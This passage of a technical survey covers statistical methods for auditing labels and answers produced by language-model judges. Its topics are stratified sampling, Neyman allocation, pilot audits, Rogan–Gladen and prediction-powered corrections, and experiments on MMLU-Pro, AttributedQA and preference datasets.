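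These limits apply to the overall error rate. An auditor may instead want a separate estimate for the confident stratum, which Cochran advises treating as a population in its own right. Raising the number of confident audits from 533 to 900, out of 1,000 in total, lowers the standard error of that stratum's rate only from 0.31 to 0.24 percentage points, when the rate itself is only 0.5%. Lowering it to 0.1 points would take nearly 5,000 audits. An organisation that needs this figure should run a larger audit, because reallocating 1,000 checks would make the overall estimate much less precise and still leave the stratum's rate uncertain.

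Another possible aim is to find at least one confident error, for example to learn what such errors look like. If 0.5% of confident labels are wrong, auditing 598 of them at random gives a 95% chance of finding one, and the moderate design already audits more than that. Experts who hand-pick suspicious labels may find examples sooner, but those labels have no known inclusion probability, so they can't be included in the weighted estimate.

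The case for heavier oversampling is stronger if a confident error does more harm than other errors, for instance because nobody downstream checks labels with high confidence. The auditor should then estimate total harm rather than the number of errors. If each confident error does three times as much harm as any other, the confident stratum's standard deviation triples, and Neyman allocation gives it 774 audits instead of 533. The auditor should state the factor of three before drawing the sample, because it moves about a quarter of the budget to the confident stratum.

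## GPT-5.5's answers to MMLU-Pro, audited by stated confidence

Choi and colleagues tested equal, proportional and Neyman allocation on answers whose correctness they already knew. They gave ten language models 8,000 questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of reasoning about text. Each model had to return the letter of one option, a justification of at most 30 words and its estimated probability of being right, as a whole number from 1 to 100. The audits below concern GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model that got 80.54% of the answers right.

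The researchers sorted GPT-5.5's answers by stated confidence into five bands, each 0.2 wide, and merged neighbouring bands until each held at least 25 answers. In each simulated audit, they drew answers at random from every band, checked only those against the answer key, and estimated the model's accuracy from the results. They ran 5,000 audits for each of five budgets and each way of dividing the budget among the bands.

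The estimates had almost no bias under any allocation, but some allocations gave much more precise estimates than others. The table gives the root-mean-square error, a measure of the typical distance between estimate and truth, for audits of 200 answers. The last column converts this error into an effective sample size.

| Division of the 200 audits | Root-mean-square error (points) | Effective sample size |
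|---|---|---|
| Equal | 4.56 | about 75 |
| Proportional | 2.46 | about 250 |
| Neyman, with the true variances | 2.41 | about 260 |

Equal allocation wasted well over half of the audits. Neyman allocation's error was only 2% lower than proportional allocation's, even though it used variances that no real auditor would know. Some of that difference may be chance, because 5,000 simulations determine each error only to within about 1%.

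### One crowded band

Equal allocation did badly because GPT-5.5 gave most of its answers a similar, high confidence. For example, in a made-up population with about the same accuracy, 7,200 of the 8,000 answers are in the top band, and 86% of those are right. The other 800 are spread evenly over three lower bands, and 30% of those are right. Equal allocation checks 50 answers in each band, so only a quarter of the audits go to the band with nine tenths of the answers. The standard error is 4.4 points, and over 99% of the variance comes from the top band. Proportional allocation checks 180 answers in the top band and has a standard error of 2.5 points.

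Neyman allocation would check 174 answers in the top band, only six fewer than proportional allocation, and its standard error would also round to 2.5. The standard deviation of a right-or-wrong outcome changes little unless one outcome is rare, and here it is 0.35 in the top band and 0.46 in the others. Neyman allocation was worthwhile in the pipeline with 100,000 accepted labels because the standard deviation was 0.07 in the confident stratum and 0.40 in the least confident one. GPT-5.5 was wrong on almost a fifth of all questions, so the top band, which held most of its answers, couldn't have had a very low error rate.

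This limits what an auditor of accepted labels can learn from the experiment. The top band covers every confidence above 0.8, so if a judge accepted only labels above that threshold, they would all fall in one stratum and there would be no other strata to divide the audit sample between. The simulated audits also covered all of the model's answers, including those that a labelling pipeline would have sent to people. The experiment therefore didn't test whether finer bands above 0.8 would separate good accepted labels from bad ones.

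Finer bands may not help if the model states nearly the same number every time. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) reports this for GPT-5.6 Sol, a later OpenAI model. In a test with buried evidence, the model stated a confidence of 90 or more for 118 answers and between 60 and 89 for only five. The 118 had an average confidence of 98.4, but 81.4% were right. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) instead cuts the strata at quantiles of confidence, so that each holds the same number of items. Equal and proportional allocation are then the same, which removes the loss in the table, but answers that share a stated confidence, such as 99, still can't be separated.

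### Overconfidence without bias

On MMLU-Pro, answers with higher stated confidence were usually more accurate, but several of the ten models were strongly overconfident. Claude Sonnet 5 was the best calibrated. On MMMU-Pro, the test with images, eight models were overconfident, and they got between 27.2% and 63.5% of the questions right.

This did not bias the simulated audits, which used confidence only to sort the answers. Estimating accuracy directly from stated confidence would be much riskier. Even for Claude Sonnet 5 on MMMU-Pro, confidence and accuracy differed by 10.1 points, nearly three times the largest possible standard error of a simple random audit of 200 answers (3.5 points).

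For an audit of 200 answers under proportional allocation, Hoeffding's inequality guarantees only that the estimate will be off by five points or more in at most 74% of audits. The simulation's error of 2.46 points implies that this happens in about 4% of audits.

### Ten pilot audits per stratum

Because the true variances aren't known beforehand, Choi and colleagues also describe a two-stage audit. The auditor first checks ten random labels in every stratum to estimate each stratum's standard deviation, then uses Neyman's rule to allocate the rest of the budget among the unchecked labels.

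A confident stratum whose ten pilot labels all turned out right would then get no further audits. To prevent this, the method adds half a label to the count of right labels and half to the count of wrong ones. With $x$ errors among $m$ pilot labels, the planning rate and standard deviation are

$$\tilde p = \frac{x+\tfrac12}{m+1}, \qquad \tilde S = \sqrt{\tilde p\,(1-\tilde p)} .$$

With no errors among ten labels, the planning rate is 4.5% and the standard deviation is 0.21. The auditor uses these numbers only to decide where to look next, so they can't bias the final estimate.

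*Design-Based Validation Method of EHR Algorithms to Address Partial Verification Bias* (2026) applies the same half-count to health records that an algorithm has classed as negative. Missed cases there correspond to confident errors here, and doctors' charts replace the expert audit. The half-count has a Bayesian justification because it gives the average estimate under the Jeffreys prior, a standard starting assumption about an unknown proportion. The pilot results also determine whether that design departs from simple random sampling.

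Here is what the two-stage method would do in the pipeline with 100,000 accepted labels and 1,000 audits, if the pilot turned out in a typical way:

| Stratum | True standard deviation | Errors in ten pilot audits | Planning value | Second-stage audits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | 0.071 | 0 | 0.208 | 739 |
| Middle | 0.196 | 0 | 0.208 | 138 |
| Least confident | 0.400 | 2 | 0.419 | 93 |

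The pilot provides too little information to distinguish an error rate of 0.5% from one of 4%, so the half-count treats the confident and middle strata alike. The confident stratum gets 739 audits, whereas Neyman allocation with the true rates would give it 533. The standard error is 0.39 points, compared with 0.33 for Neyman allocation and 0.42 for proportional allocation. The variance is about a third higher than under Neyman allocation.

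Economists have studied the same problem in dividing experimental participants between treatment and control groups, which is like dividing audits between two strata of equal size. Cai and Rafi (2022), in *On the Performance of the Neyman Allocation with Small Pilots*, show that Neyman allocation with estimated variances can be worse than an even split. With normally distributed outcomes and a pilot of 20 people, it is worse whenever the ratio of the two standard deviations is between 0.70 and 1.43. With a pilot of 50, the range is 0.81 to 1.23. They also warn against the method when a few extreme outcomes account for much of the variance, which is the case when errors are rare.

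In simulations based on four field experiments, Yamin (2026, *When and How to Pilot*) found that Neyman allocation estimated from a pilot of 30 had an infinite average loss in six of nine settings, because a group with identical pilot outcomes could get no further observations. In a stratified setting, its average variance was 72% above the minimum, compared with at most 5.59% for the rule that ignored the pilot. Yamin proposes computing a confidence interval for each standard deviation and applying Neyman's formula to the midpoints. If ten out of ten labels are right, an ordinary 95% interval for the error rate runs from 0 to 31%, which puts the midpoint for the standard deviation at 0.23. The half-count gives 0.21, so it is about as cautious.

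A larger pilot gives the planner more information. Yamin's rule of thumb is a pilot of about $n^{2/3}$ for a total budget of $n$, or 100 labels out of 1,000. Split evenly over three strata, that gives 33 labels each. If none of the 33 confident labels were wrong, the planning value for that stratum would fall from 0.21 to 0.12. For GPT-5.5's answers, no pilot could have helped much, because even allocating by the true variances improved on proportional allocation by only 0.05 points.

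### Why the two stages need separate treatment

Estimating a stratum's error rate by pooling its audited labels from both stages can introduce bias, because the pilot results influence how many labels are audited in the second stage.

Suppose a stratum has 1,000 labels, 100 of them wrong, and the auditor checks ten in a pilot. The auditor then checks ten more if the pilot finds no errors, or 90 more if it finds any. The pilot finds none 35% of the time, and the error rate in the pooled sample of 20 labels then averages 5.1%. The other 65% of the time, the pooled sample has 100 labels and its error rate averages 10.5%. Over all possible audits, the pooled rate averages 8.6%, below the true rate of 10%, because the pilot makes up half of the pooled sample when it finds no errors but only a tenth when it finds some.

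Nie, Tian and colleagues (2017), in *Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias*, prove that averages are generally too low when high early results lead to more sampling, under conditions that many sampling procedures satisfy. In an audit, early errors lead to more checks, so pooling the checks understates the error rate of the accepted labels.

The estimator of Choi and colleagues avoids this by counting the pilot labels only for themselves. Let $x_h$ be the number of errors among the $m_h$ pilot labels in stratum $h$, and $\hat p_{2h}$ the share wrong in the second-stage sample. The estimated error rate of the stratum is

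$$\hat p_h = \frac{x_h + (N_h-m_h)\,\hat p_{2h}}{N_h} .$$

After the pilot, the size of the second sample is fixed, and its labels are a random draw from those that remain. Its error rate therefore matches that of the remaining labels on average, whatever the pilot found. In the example, 100 wrong labels remain among the other 990 if the pilot finds no errors, and 98 remain if it finds two. In both cases, the known and estimated errors add up to 100 on average. Each remainder needs at least one second-stage audit, because otherwise there is no error rate to multiply by the number of labels in it.

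However, the pilot adds almost nothing to the precision of the estimate, because its ten labels in a stratum of 80,000 represent only themselves. The pipeline effectively loses 30 of its 1,000 audits this way. That is a small loss, but a pilot of 100 would lose a tenth of the audits. An auditor can recover part of the loss by averaging the error rates of the two stages with weights chosen before the pilot. This estimate is also unbiased, because the pilot's result can't change the weights.

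### What the checked labels prove on their own

Choi and colleagues also give a general formula for the range of error rates that the checked labels allow without random selection, which was 10% to 70% in the ten-label example. Let $f_h=n_h/N_h$ be the audited fraction of stratum $h$. The lowest possible error rate assumes that every unchecked label is right, and the highest that every one is wrong:

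$$\sum_h W_hf_h\,\hat p_h \;\le\; p \;\le\; \sum_h W_h\left(f_h\,\hat p_h + 1-f_h\right) .$$

The *identification bounds* on the error rate are its values if every unchecked answer is right and if every unchecked answer is wrong. If 200 audits of GPT-5.5's 8,000 answers find 39 wrong, the bounds are 0.5% and 98%. The distance between them is always the unchecked share of the answers, here 97.5%, so no choice of strata or allocation for the 200 audits can narrow it.

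Such bounds are too wide to report as an estimate, but the same reasoning helps when results are missing for part of a random sample. Suppose experts can't decide whether 10 of the 200 labels in an audit with proportional allocation are right. The estimated error rate is five percentage points higher if all ten are counted as wrong than if all ten are counted as right. If the estimate is around 2%, the undecided labels add more uncertainty than sampling error does.

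### A second model as verifier

Instead of checking labels directly, experts can measure how often another model makes mistakes, and the auditor can then let that model check everything. Let $\theta$ be the share of answers that are right. If the verifier accepts a share $s$ of the right answers and a share $\alpha$ of the wrong ones, the share it accepts overall is

$$q = s\,\theta + \alpha\,(1-\theta), \qquad\text{so}\qquad \theta = \frac{q-\alpha}{s-\alpha} .$$

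This is the *Rogan–Gladen correction*, which comes from studies that estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. If a verifier accepts 95% of right answers, 40% of wrong ones and 84% of all answers, then $\theta$ is $0.44/0.55$, or 80%.

The formula divides by the gap $s-\alpha$, so it is undefined when a verifier accepts right and wrong answers equally often (*The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*) and unstable when the gap is small (*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, 2026). In *Sensitivity and specificity in prevalence studies*, Izbicki, Diniz and Bastos (2020) criticise the usual form of the formula for treating $s$ and $\alpha$ as known, and note that it often returns negative disease rates.

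Choi and colleagues had eight models check each other's MMLU-Pro answers, which gave 56 pairs of verifier and answering model and 413,562 usable judgments. For each pair, they compared the number of human labels needed for a simple random audit with the number needed to measure the verifier's error rates, at the same precision. The ratio, with unlimited free judgments from the verifier, is

$$\eta = \frac{\theta(1-\theta)(s-\alpha)^2}{\left[\theta\sqrt{s(1-s)}+(1-\theta)\sqrt{\alpha(1-\alpha)}\right]^2} .$$

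A verifier saves human labels if $\eta$ is above 1. This was true of only 6 of the 56 pairs, none of them on MMMU-Pro. The best pair was GPT-5.5 checking Llama-3.1-8B, a much smaller model, with $\eta$ = 1.45. Claude Sonnet 5 judged 84% of GPT-5.5's answers correctly, but its $\eta$ was 0.25, so using it would require four times as many human labels as a direct audit. A verifier that accepted every GPT-5.5 answer would be correct 80.5% of the time and have no gap.

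Even these ratios overstate the verifier's benefit. They assume that the auditor can divide the human labels optimally between right and wrong answers, which requires knowing the verifier's error rates and finding the wrong answers for free. They are also measured against a simple random audit, which stratification can improve on. With the price of the verifier's judgments included, the six pairs saved money only if a human label cost more than a break-even price, which ranged from about $0.09 to $21.55.

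Accepted labels are a much harder case than exam answers because so few are wrong. The verifier with rates of 95% and 40% has a ratio of 0.65 when 80% of answers are right. When 98% are right, as in the pipeline, the ratio falls to 0.12, and measuring the verifier takes over eight times as many expert labels as auditing directly. The original judge can't serve as the verifier because it has accepted every label. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a batch of chatbot conversations in which the judge flagged no defects and the corrected number was zero or less, but human reviewers confirmed 23.

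Other tests also show that the method's value depends on the task. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, tried seven judges on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two chatbot responses, and none beat human labels alone. On AlpacaEval, another benchmark, the fairly weak GPT-4.1-mini beat them. They favour the correction because it stays unbiased when the human-labelled set has a different share of right answers from the set being evaluated, provided that $s$ and $\alpha$ are the same in both. This condition is doubtful for accepted labels, because a wrong label that got past one judge probably looks more convincing than other wrong labels, so a second model would accept it more often.

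The poor results from the 56 pairs count against this correction but don't rule out other uses of a second model. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, prove that for large samples the correction is less precise than the difference estimator, which adjusts the model's average verdict by its average disagreement with people, unless the model is perfect. On Chatbot Arena votes, with a tenth of them available as human labels, the correction's 90% intervals for a win rate were 0.76 to 0.96 wide, which made them close to useless because a win rate can only be between 0 and 1. The difference estimator's intervals were 0.35 to 0.44 wide.

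### When the expert is wrong

The simulated audits took MMLU-Pro's answer key as the truth. This is easier to do with multiple-choice questions than with most labelling tasks, but answer keys have errors too. Land (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, found that benchmarks often copy wrong labels from older ones. Of the items Land's method flagged as suspicious, 81% proved to be mislabelled or a matter of opinion, as did 3% of the items it did not flag.

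Choi and colleagues treat a fallible expert as one more imperfect test. If the expert rejects a share $u$ of right labels and a share $v$ of wrong ones, the audit measures

$$r = v\,p + u\,(1-p)$$

instead of the error rate $p$. In the confident stratum of the pipeline, 0.5% of labels are wrong. An expert who catches 90% of wrong labels and mistakenly rejects 1% of right ones would record an error rate of 1.4%, nearly three times the truth, and auditing more labels wouldn't change that.

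Solving for $p$ gives the Rogan–Gladen correction again, but when errors are rare, a small mistake in the expert's assumed error rates can change the estimate a lot. If the expert rejects 0.8% of right labels and the auditor corrects for 1%, the estimate is 0.28% instead of 0.5%. When nobody knows the expert's error rates, a single opinion per label can't determine $p$ without further assumptions. Choi and colleagues suggest repeated labels or a ruling by another expert.

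In an audit of 650 confident labels, the expert with these error rates would record about nine errors, only three of them real. Having a second expert recheck those nine would add less than 1% to a total of 1,000 audits and remove most of the false alarms, as long as the two experts don't tend to make the same mistakes.

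## Human preference data and question answering: using the judge's scores to sample and to estimate

The methods so far use the judge's confidence only to sort labels into strata, and they compute estimates from expert checks alone. The *difference estimator* also uses the judge's scores in the estimate. It averages the scores over all labels, then corrects the result by the average gap between the expert's verdict and the judge's score in the audit sample. In the tests by Chen and colleagues, it was more precise than the Rogan–Gladen correction.

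### Five answers and two checks

Suppose a judge has scored five answers. The score $s_i$ is the judge's estimated probability that answer $i$ is wrong, or one minus its confidence.

| Answer | Judge's score | Expert's verdict (1 = wrong) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | 0 | −0.1 |
| B | 0.1 | 0 | −0.1 |
| C | 0.2 | 0 | −0.2 |
| D | 0.6 | 1 | +0.4 |
| E | 0.5 | 1 | +0.5 |

The scores average 0.30, but 40% of the answers are wrong. An auditor who doesn't know this checks two answers at random, say A and D. Their gaps average 0.15, so the auditor adds 0.15 to 0.30 and estimates that 45% of the answers are wrong. In general,

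$$\hat p_D = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} s_i + \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{audit}}\frac{y_i-s_i}{\pi_i} .$$

The second term is the Horvitz–Thompson estimate of the average gap over all the answers, which is unbiased. The true average gap plus the average score equals $p$, so the whole estimate is unbiased too, however poor the scores are. Over the ten possible pairs of answers, the estimates average 40%, with a standard error of 17.7 points, compared with 30 for the raw share of wrong answers in the pair.

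The estimate is more precise because the gaps vary less than the verdicts do. Adding the same amount to every score would not change the estimate, since the correction would cancel it. Scores that are negatively correlated with the verdicts make the estimate less precise. If the scores for A to E were 0.6, 0.5, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1, the estimates would still average 40%, but with a standard error of 41 points, and the auditor would get a more precise estimate by ignoring the judge.

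A tuning weight $\lambda$ lets the auditor rely on the scores more or less heavily. For a simple random sample the estimator becomes

$$\hat p_\lambda = \bar y_{\text{audit}} + \lambda\,(\bar s_{\text{all}} - \bar s_{\text{audit}}) .$$

With $\lambda=0$ the estimator is the plain average of the verdicts, and with $\lambda=1$ it is the difference estimator. The variance is smallest when $\lambda$ equals the covariance of verdicts and scores divided by the variance of the scores. For the five answers in the table, this value is 2.27, and using it lowers the standard error to 6.9 points. It is above 1 because the scores rise with the verdicts but much less steeply. In practice, an auditor has to estimate $\lambda$ from the audited labels, which adds noise when there are few of them.

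In machine learning the difference estimator goes by the name *prediction-powered inference*, and the version with a tuning weight is called PPI++.

### A separate correction in each stratum

A judge may be accurate on one kind of question and poor on another. It is easier to confirm an answer that appears in Wikipedia than to refute one when a search finds nothing either way. Fisch, Maynez and colleagues (2024), in *Stratified Prediction-Powered Inference for Hybrid Language Model Evaluation*, therefore gave each stratum its own correction and its own tuning weight:

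$$\hat p = \sum_h W_h\left[\hat p_h + \lambda_h\,(\bar s_h - \bar s_{h,\text{audit}})\right] .$$

Here $\bar s_h$ is the average score in stratum $h$ and $\bar s_{h,\text{audit}}$ is the average among its audited labels. The method is called StratPPI. In a simulation with two equal strata, where the judge's scores were biased by a different amount in each, ordinary PPI++ was barely better than using human labels alone, while StratPPI was much more precise.

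They also tested StratPPI on real data, divided into ten strata by the judge's score. For machine-written summaries, PPI++ made confidence intervals up to about 10% narrower than human labels alone did, and StratPPI up to about 20%. The corresponding figures were 20% and 30% for question answering and 25% and 35% for photographs of galaxies. With 300 human ratings of the summaries, StratPPI was about as precise as 600 ratings without it.

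These comparisons don't show how much of the gain came from the sampling and how much from the estimator. StratPPI changed both, and neither baseline was a plain average of human labels from a stratified sample.

### Dividing the labels by the judge's own uncertainty

Neyman allocation needs a standard deviation for each stratum, and Fisch and colleagues proposed calculating it from the scores. A score of $s$ implies that the verdict has a variance of $s(1-s)$. For right-or-wrong outcomes, their planning variance for a stratum is the average of these values plus the variance of the scores themselves, and the sum simplifies:

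$$\hat\sigma_h^2 = \overline{s(1-s)} + \mathrm{Var}(s) = \bar s_h\,(1-\bar s_h) .$$

The plan therefore depends only on the stratum's average score. If that average is 0.01, the planning standard deviation is 0.10 whether 1% or 23% of the labels are wrong. When 23% are wrong, the real standard deviation is 0.42, so the rule gives the stratum less than a quarter of the labels per item that its real variation would justify, relative to strata with accurate scores. The misled planner made the same mistake in the pipeline with 100,000 accepted labels.

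The rule worked well on the galaxies, narrowing the intervals by about another 10 percentage points. It did worse on votes from Chatbot Arena, where the score was the average of ten verdicts from Google's Gemini Ultra. If all ten favoured the same chatbot, the implied variance was zero, even though people might have disagreed. Fisch and colleagues found the scores poorly calibrated and the allocation "overly aggressive" at larger budgets, though it still helped at small ones.

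### Twenty-seven matched comparisons

In *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of each step separately. They started with data in which people had labelled every item, hid the labels, and revealed only those that a sampling method selected, so that they could compare each estimate with the true average.

AlpacaFarm (648 pairs), Chatbot Arena (2,870) and HelpSteer3 (2,017) record which of two chatbot responses people preferred. A Mistral model and a Qwen model each judged every pair in both orders, because a judge's verdict can depend on which response comes first. The fourth dataset, AttributedQA, has 1,000 answers from each of 19 question-answering systems. Five people decided by majority whether the cited evidence supported each answer, and an automatic checker called AutoAIS supplied the scores. Chatbot Arena provided two quantities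 to estimate, so the two judges and three preference datasets gave eight configurations, in addition to the 19 question-answering systems.

The main budget allowed human labels for a quarter of the items. The reference method divided the items into ten equal strata by score, within natural groups such as coding tasks if the data had them. It then sampled in proportion to stratum size and took the weighted average of the human labels. The researchers tested corrections by applying them to the same labels as the reference, and tested allocations by keeping the estimator and changing how many labels each stratum got. Pilot labels counted towards the budget, so a method that used 50 of its 250 labels on a pilot had 200 left.

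The table gives the mean squared error of each alternative as a multiple of the reference. Values below 1 are improvements.

| Alternative to the reference | Eight preference configurations | 19 AttributedQA systems |
|---|---|---|
| No score strata | 1.07 to 1.62 | 1.48 to 2.96 |
| Correction with the best possible weights | 0.97 to 0.99 | 0.95 to 0.99 |
| Correction with weights fitted to the labels | 1.00 to 1.01 | 0.97 to 1.01 |
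| Allocation by the judge's uncertainty | 0.93 to 1.04 | 0.51 to 1.72 |
| Allocation learned from a pilot, all labels pooled | 1.00 to 1.60 | 0.52 to 1.97 |

Proportional stratification gave the most dependable gain. For the system that benefited most, a simple random sample would need about 500 labels to match 250 stratified ones. The gain disappeared when Liu and colleagues shuffled the scores among the items, so stratification helped only because the scores were informative.

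Like the MMLU-Pro test, these datasets include all of a system's outputs, so errors are much more common in them than among accepted labels. The highest-scoring strata most closely resemble confidently accepted labels.

### Why strata and corrections remove the same variance

A correction added little after stratification because both methods remove the variation in outcomes that the scores predict. Suppose the scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and are perfectly calibrated, so that 30% of the answers with a score of 0.3 are wrong. The outcomes then have a variance of 1/4, which is the sum of 1/12 from variation in the scores and 1/6 from variation among answers with the same score. The difference estimator removes the 1/12 that comes from the scores.

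Proportional strata remove the differences between the strata's averages. With $K$ equal strata, the scores within each one cover only a $K$th of the full range, so their variance is $1/(12K^2)$. Only this remainder is left for the correction:

| Number of strata | Variance per label without correction | Variance per label with correction | Further reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2500 | 0.1667 | 33% |
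| 2 | 0.1875 | 0.1667 | 11% |
| 5 | 0.1700 | 0.1667 | 2% |
| 10 | 0.1675 | 0.1667 | 0.5% |

The preference data show the same overlap between stratifying by score and correcting with it. Without score strata, a fitted linear correction lowered the mean squared error by 5% to 38%. Ten score strata without a correction lowered it by 7% to 38%. Adding a correction with a separate weight in each of the ten strata then raised the error by 3% to 9%, because each weight was fitted to few labels and the correction had little left to predict. Sharing one weight across the strata of a group avoided most of this increase. Curved corrections did no better, changing the error by −1% to +3%.

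Fogliato and colleagues reported much the same result for image classifiers in 2024. When they stratified the sample by the model's scores, the difference estimator and the plain stratified average performed similarly.

When errors are rare, neither method reduces variance much. If the judge's scores in the pipeline with 100,000 labels matched the true error rates of the three strata (0.5%, 4% and 20%), the difference estimator would lower the variance of a simple random sample by 9.5%, the same reduction that proportional strata achieve. Finer scores within the confident stratum would hardly help. If they split it into halves with error rates of 0.2% and 0.8%, correcting for the difference would lower that stratum's variance by only 0.2%.

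Unequal allocation can lower the variance further because it affects the variation that scores don't predict. In the even-score example, that variation is largest near a score of 0.5, and Neyman allocation over ten strata lowers the variance by another 6%. The gain is much larger in the pipeline.

### When high scores hide wrong answers

Liu and colleagues tested the allocation rule of Fisch and colleagues, adapting it to each dataset's type of label and using the plain stratified average as the estimator. The rule lowered the error for 13 of the 19 question-answering systems and raised it for the other six, in one case by 72%.

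The largest gain, 49.5%, was for a system called RTR-2. In each of its five lowest-scoring strata, people gave every answer the same verdict. Proportional allocation used half of its 250 labels on those strata, though one label per stratum would have been enough. The judge's scores correctly predicted little variation there, so the rule moved labels to strata where the outcomes did vary.

The 72% increase was for the system Post + rerank. AutoAIS gave the 100 answers in its top stratum scores close to 1, indicating that the evidence almost certainly supported them, but people judged the evidence insufficient for 23. Because the scores implied almost no variation within the stratum, the rule cut its labels from 25 to five, and the stratum's contribution to the variance rose more than sixfold. In a labelling audit, these 23 answers would be confident errors, and the rule moved labels away from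 them because their scores were high.

Making the scores more extreme makes this worse. When Liu and colleagues transformed the judges' probabilities so that 0.8 became 0.94, the error rose in 26 of the 27 configurations. Moving the probabilities towards the middle, so that 0.8 became 0.67, lowered the error in 20 of the 27. This change usually brought the allocation closer to proportional, and in one configuration it lowered the error even though the scores became less well calibrated. A planner who distrusts the scores can therefore reduce the error by moving the allocation closer to proportional, without fixing the scores first.

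How much an auditor can gain from unequal allocation also depends on the data. The best allocation, chosen with perfect knowledge of the human labels, would have lowered the error by only 1% to 3% on AlpacaFarm and Chatbot Arena, and by 8% to 69% on the 19 systems. On HelpSteer3 with the Qwen judge, it would have lowered the error by 11%, while allocation based on the judge's scores lowered it by 7%. This 7% reduction fell to under 3% when the budget went from a quarter of the items to a twentieth.

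### Paying for a pilot

A pilot could in principle reveal wrong answers in a stratum where the judge is confident. Liu and colleagues used a fifth of the label budget on a proportional pilot, then used the results to divide the remaining labels among the strata. The learned rule weighted each stratum by the square root of the standard deviation of the gaps between label and score in its pilot sample. The square root kept small pilots from producing extreme allocations.

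Counting the pilot labels only for themselves, as Choi and colleagues do, was expensive. Even when the second stage simply completed the proportional sample, the error was 19% higher than with a single-stage sample of the same size. For a pilot of $P$ labels in a budget of $n$, the ratio is

$$\frac{1-P/N}{1-P/n},$$

which for 50 pilot labels in a budget of 250 out of 1,000 is $0.95/0.80$, or 1.19. Averaging the two stages with weights chosen before the pilot removed the whole loss.

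With learned allocations, the method that counted each pilot label only for itself beat the reference for none of the 19 systems, and the fixed-weight average beat it for one. Pooling all the labels in a stratum beat the reference for 14 systems, despite a bias of up to 1.8 percentage points.

Part of the problem is that the pilots were small, with five labels per AttributedQA stratum. In the top stratum of Post + rerank, 23 of 100 answers lacked support, but a random sample of five would miss all 23 about 26% of the time. When that happens, the pilot appears to confirm the high scores, and the learned rule assigns few further labels to the stratum. The learned rule's pooled estimate for this system had 86% more error than the reference.

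A simpler use of the same budget worked better. Liu and colleagues kept the proportional fifth as a pilot but ignored its results when allocating the other four fifths, which they divided according to the judge's uncertainty. Because the pilot didn't influence the allocation, pooling was unbiased. This blend had a lower error than the reference for 17 of the 19 systems and a lower error than the learned rule for all 19. It also had a lower error for every system than allocating the whole budget according to the judge's uncertainty. For Post + rerank, it reduced the increase in error from 72% to 25%.

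The proportional fifth protects confident strata in the same way as moderately oversampling them relative to Neyman allocation, but it may not protect them enough. For the misled planner in the 100,000-label pipeline, the same blend would lower the standard error from 0.71 to 0.61 points, still higher than the 0.56 of a simple random sample.

Learning from the pilot did help when Liu and colleagues averaged the learned allocation of the remaining labels with the score-based one. The pooled estimate then had less error than the blend for 17 of the 19 systems, by 7% in the median case, but for only one of the eight preference configurations. Its nominal 95% intervals contained the true value only 88% to 94% of the time, compared with 75% to 91% under the learned rule alone.

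Bias was only one of the causes. The average with fixed weights and its variance estimate are both unbiased, but its intervals covered the true value only 85% to 93% of the time. A few very high variance estimates brought their mean up to the true variance, but the median estimate was only 55% to 75% of it, so most intervals were too narrow.

### Why proportional sampling comes first

For a team with no earlier human labels from similar data, Liu and colleagues recommend starting with proportional sampling within score strata and taking the weighted average of the results. This approach needs no pilot or fitted correction, and it doesn't assume that the scores show where human verdicts vary. Liu and colleagues found no reliable way to tell from the scores alone whether a more complex method would help.

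They suggest five to ten strata, or fewer for a small budget. HelpSteer3 has four natural groups, so ten strata in each makes 40 strata. With only 100 labels, 30 of the 40 strata got two labels each, and five strata per group gave a lower error than ten.

How good a more complex method looks depends on the baseline. RobustASI, for example, sets each answer's chance of selection using the judge's uncertainty and a pilot. It beat a version of itself with equal chances for 18 of the 19 systems, but beat proportional score strata for only four. It also controls the number of labels only on average, and it exceeded the budget in about 48% of runs.

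An allocation that lowers the error for most systems can still lead to worse decisions. RTR + rerank was the best of the 19 systems, with 71% of its answers supported, and allocating labels by the judge's uncertainty raised the error of the estimate for that system by 51%. With 100 labels per system, this allocation picked the wrong winner 14.2% of the time, compared with 10.1% for proportional allocation.

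The recommendation is less clear for accepted labels, because proportional allocation gave up much of the available precision in the 100,000-label pipeline. But high scores can hide variation in a large stratum that seems to have few errors. Earlier audits of similar labels would help decide how far to depart from proportional allocation, and Liu and colleagues advise using such data to compare methods before buying new labels.

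### Accepting some bias for less variance

All the corrections with a fixed weight are unbiased however badly the judge performs. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* gives up this guarantee to reduce the variance. Like the correction for a fallible expert, it assumes that the judge rejects a share $v$ of wrong answers and a share $u$ of right ones.

The method chooses the values of $p$, $v$ and $u$ that make all the observed verdicts most probable, including those on answers that only the judge has checked. With few human labels, the best-fitting $v$ and $u$ can be far from their true values, so the method restricts each to an interval calculated from the human-labelled answers. By default this is a 75% credible interval, which contains the true value with 75% probability given those labels.

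The stratified version sorts the answers into three equal groups by the judge's confidence, estimates the three quantities separately in each group, and takes a weighted average of the groups' error rates. On a collection of toxic online comments, it lowered the mean squared error by up to 23% relative to competing methods, compared with about 9% for the unstratified version. Its gain was over 30% at small budgets when estimating how often a chatbot gave unsafe responses. The competing methods included StratPPI but not a plain average of human labels within strata, so it isn't clear how much of the gain stratified sampling alone would have achieved.

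The paper's theory covers the simpler case where the analyst fixes $v$ and $u$ at assumed values. If these values are wrong, the variance shrinks as the sample grows but the bias they cause does not. The method can therefore improve accuracy with few labels and reduce it with many. A small error in $u$ causes $(1-p)/p$ times as much bias as an equal error in $v$. When 2% of labels are wrong, this ratio is 49, so errors about the judge's false-alarm rate matter most.

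An audit of accepted labels would need a second model to supply the verdicts, and that model's false-alarm rate would be hard to measure accurately enough. In a sample with 2% errors, mistaking a false-alarm rate of 2% for 1% could shift the estimate by as much as the sampling error the method was meant to reduce.

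## Pinterest's daily estimate of policy-violating views

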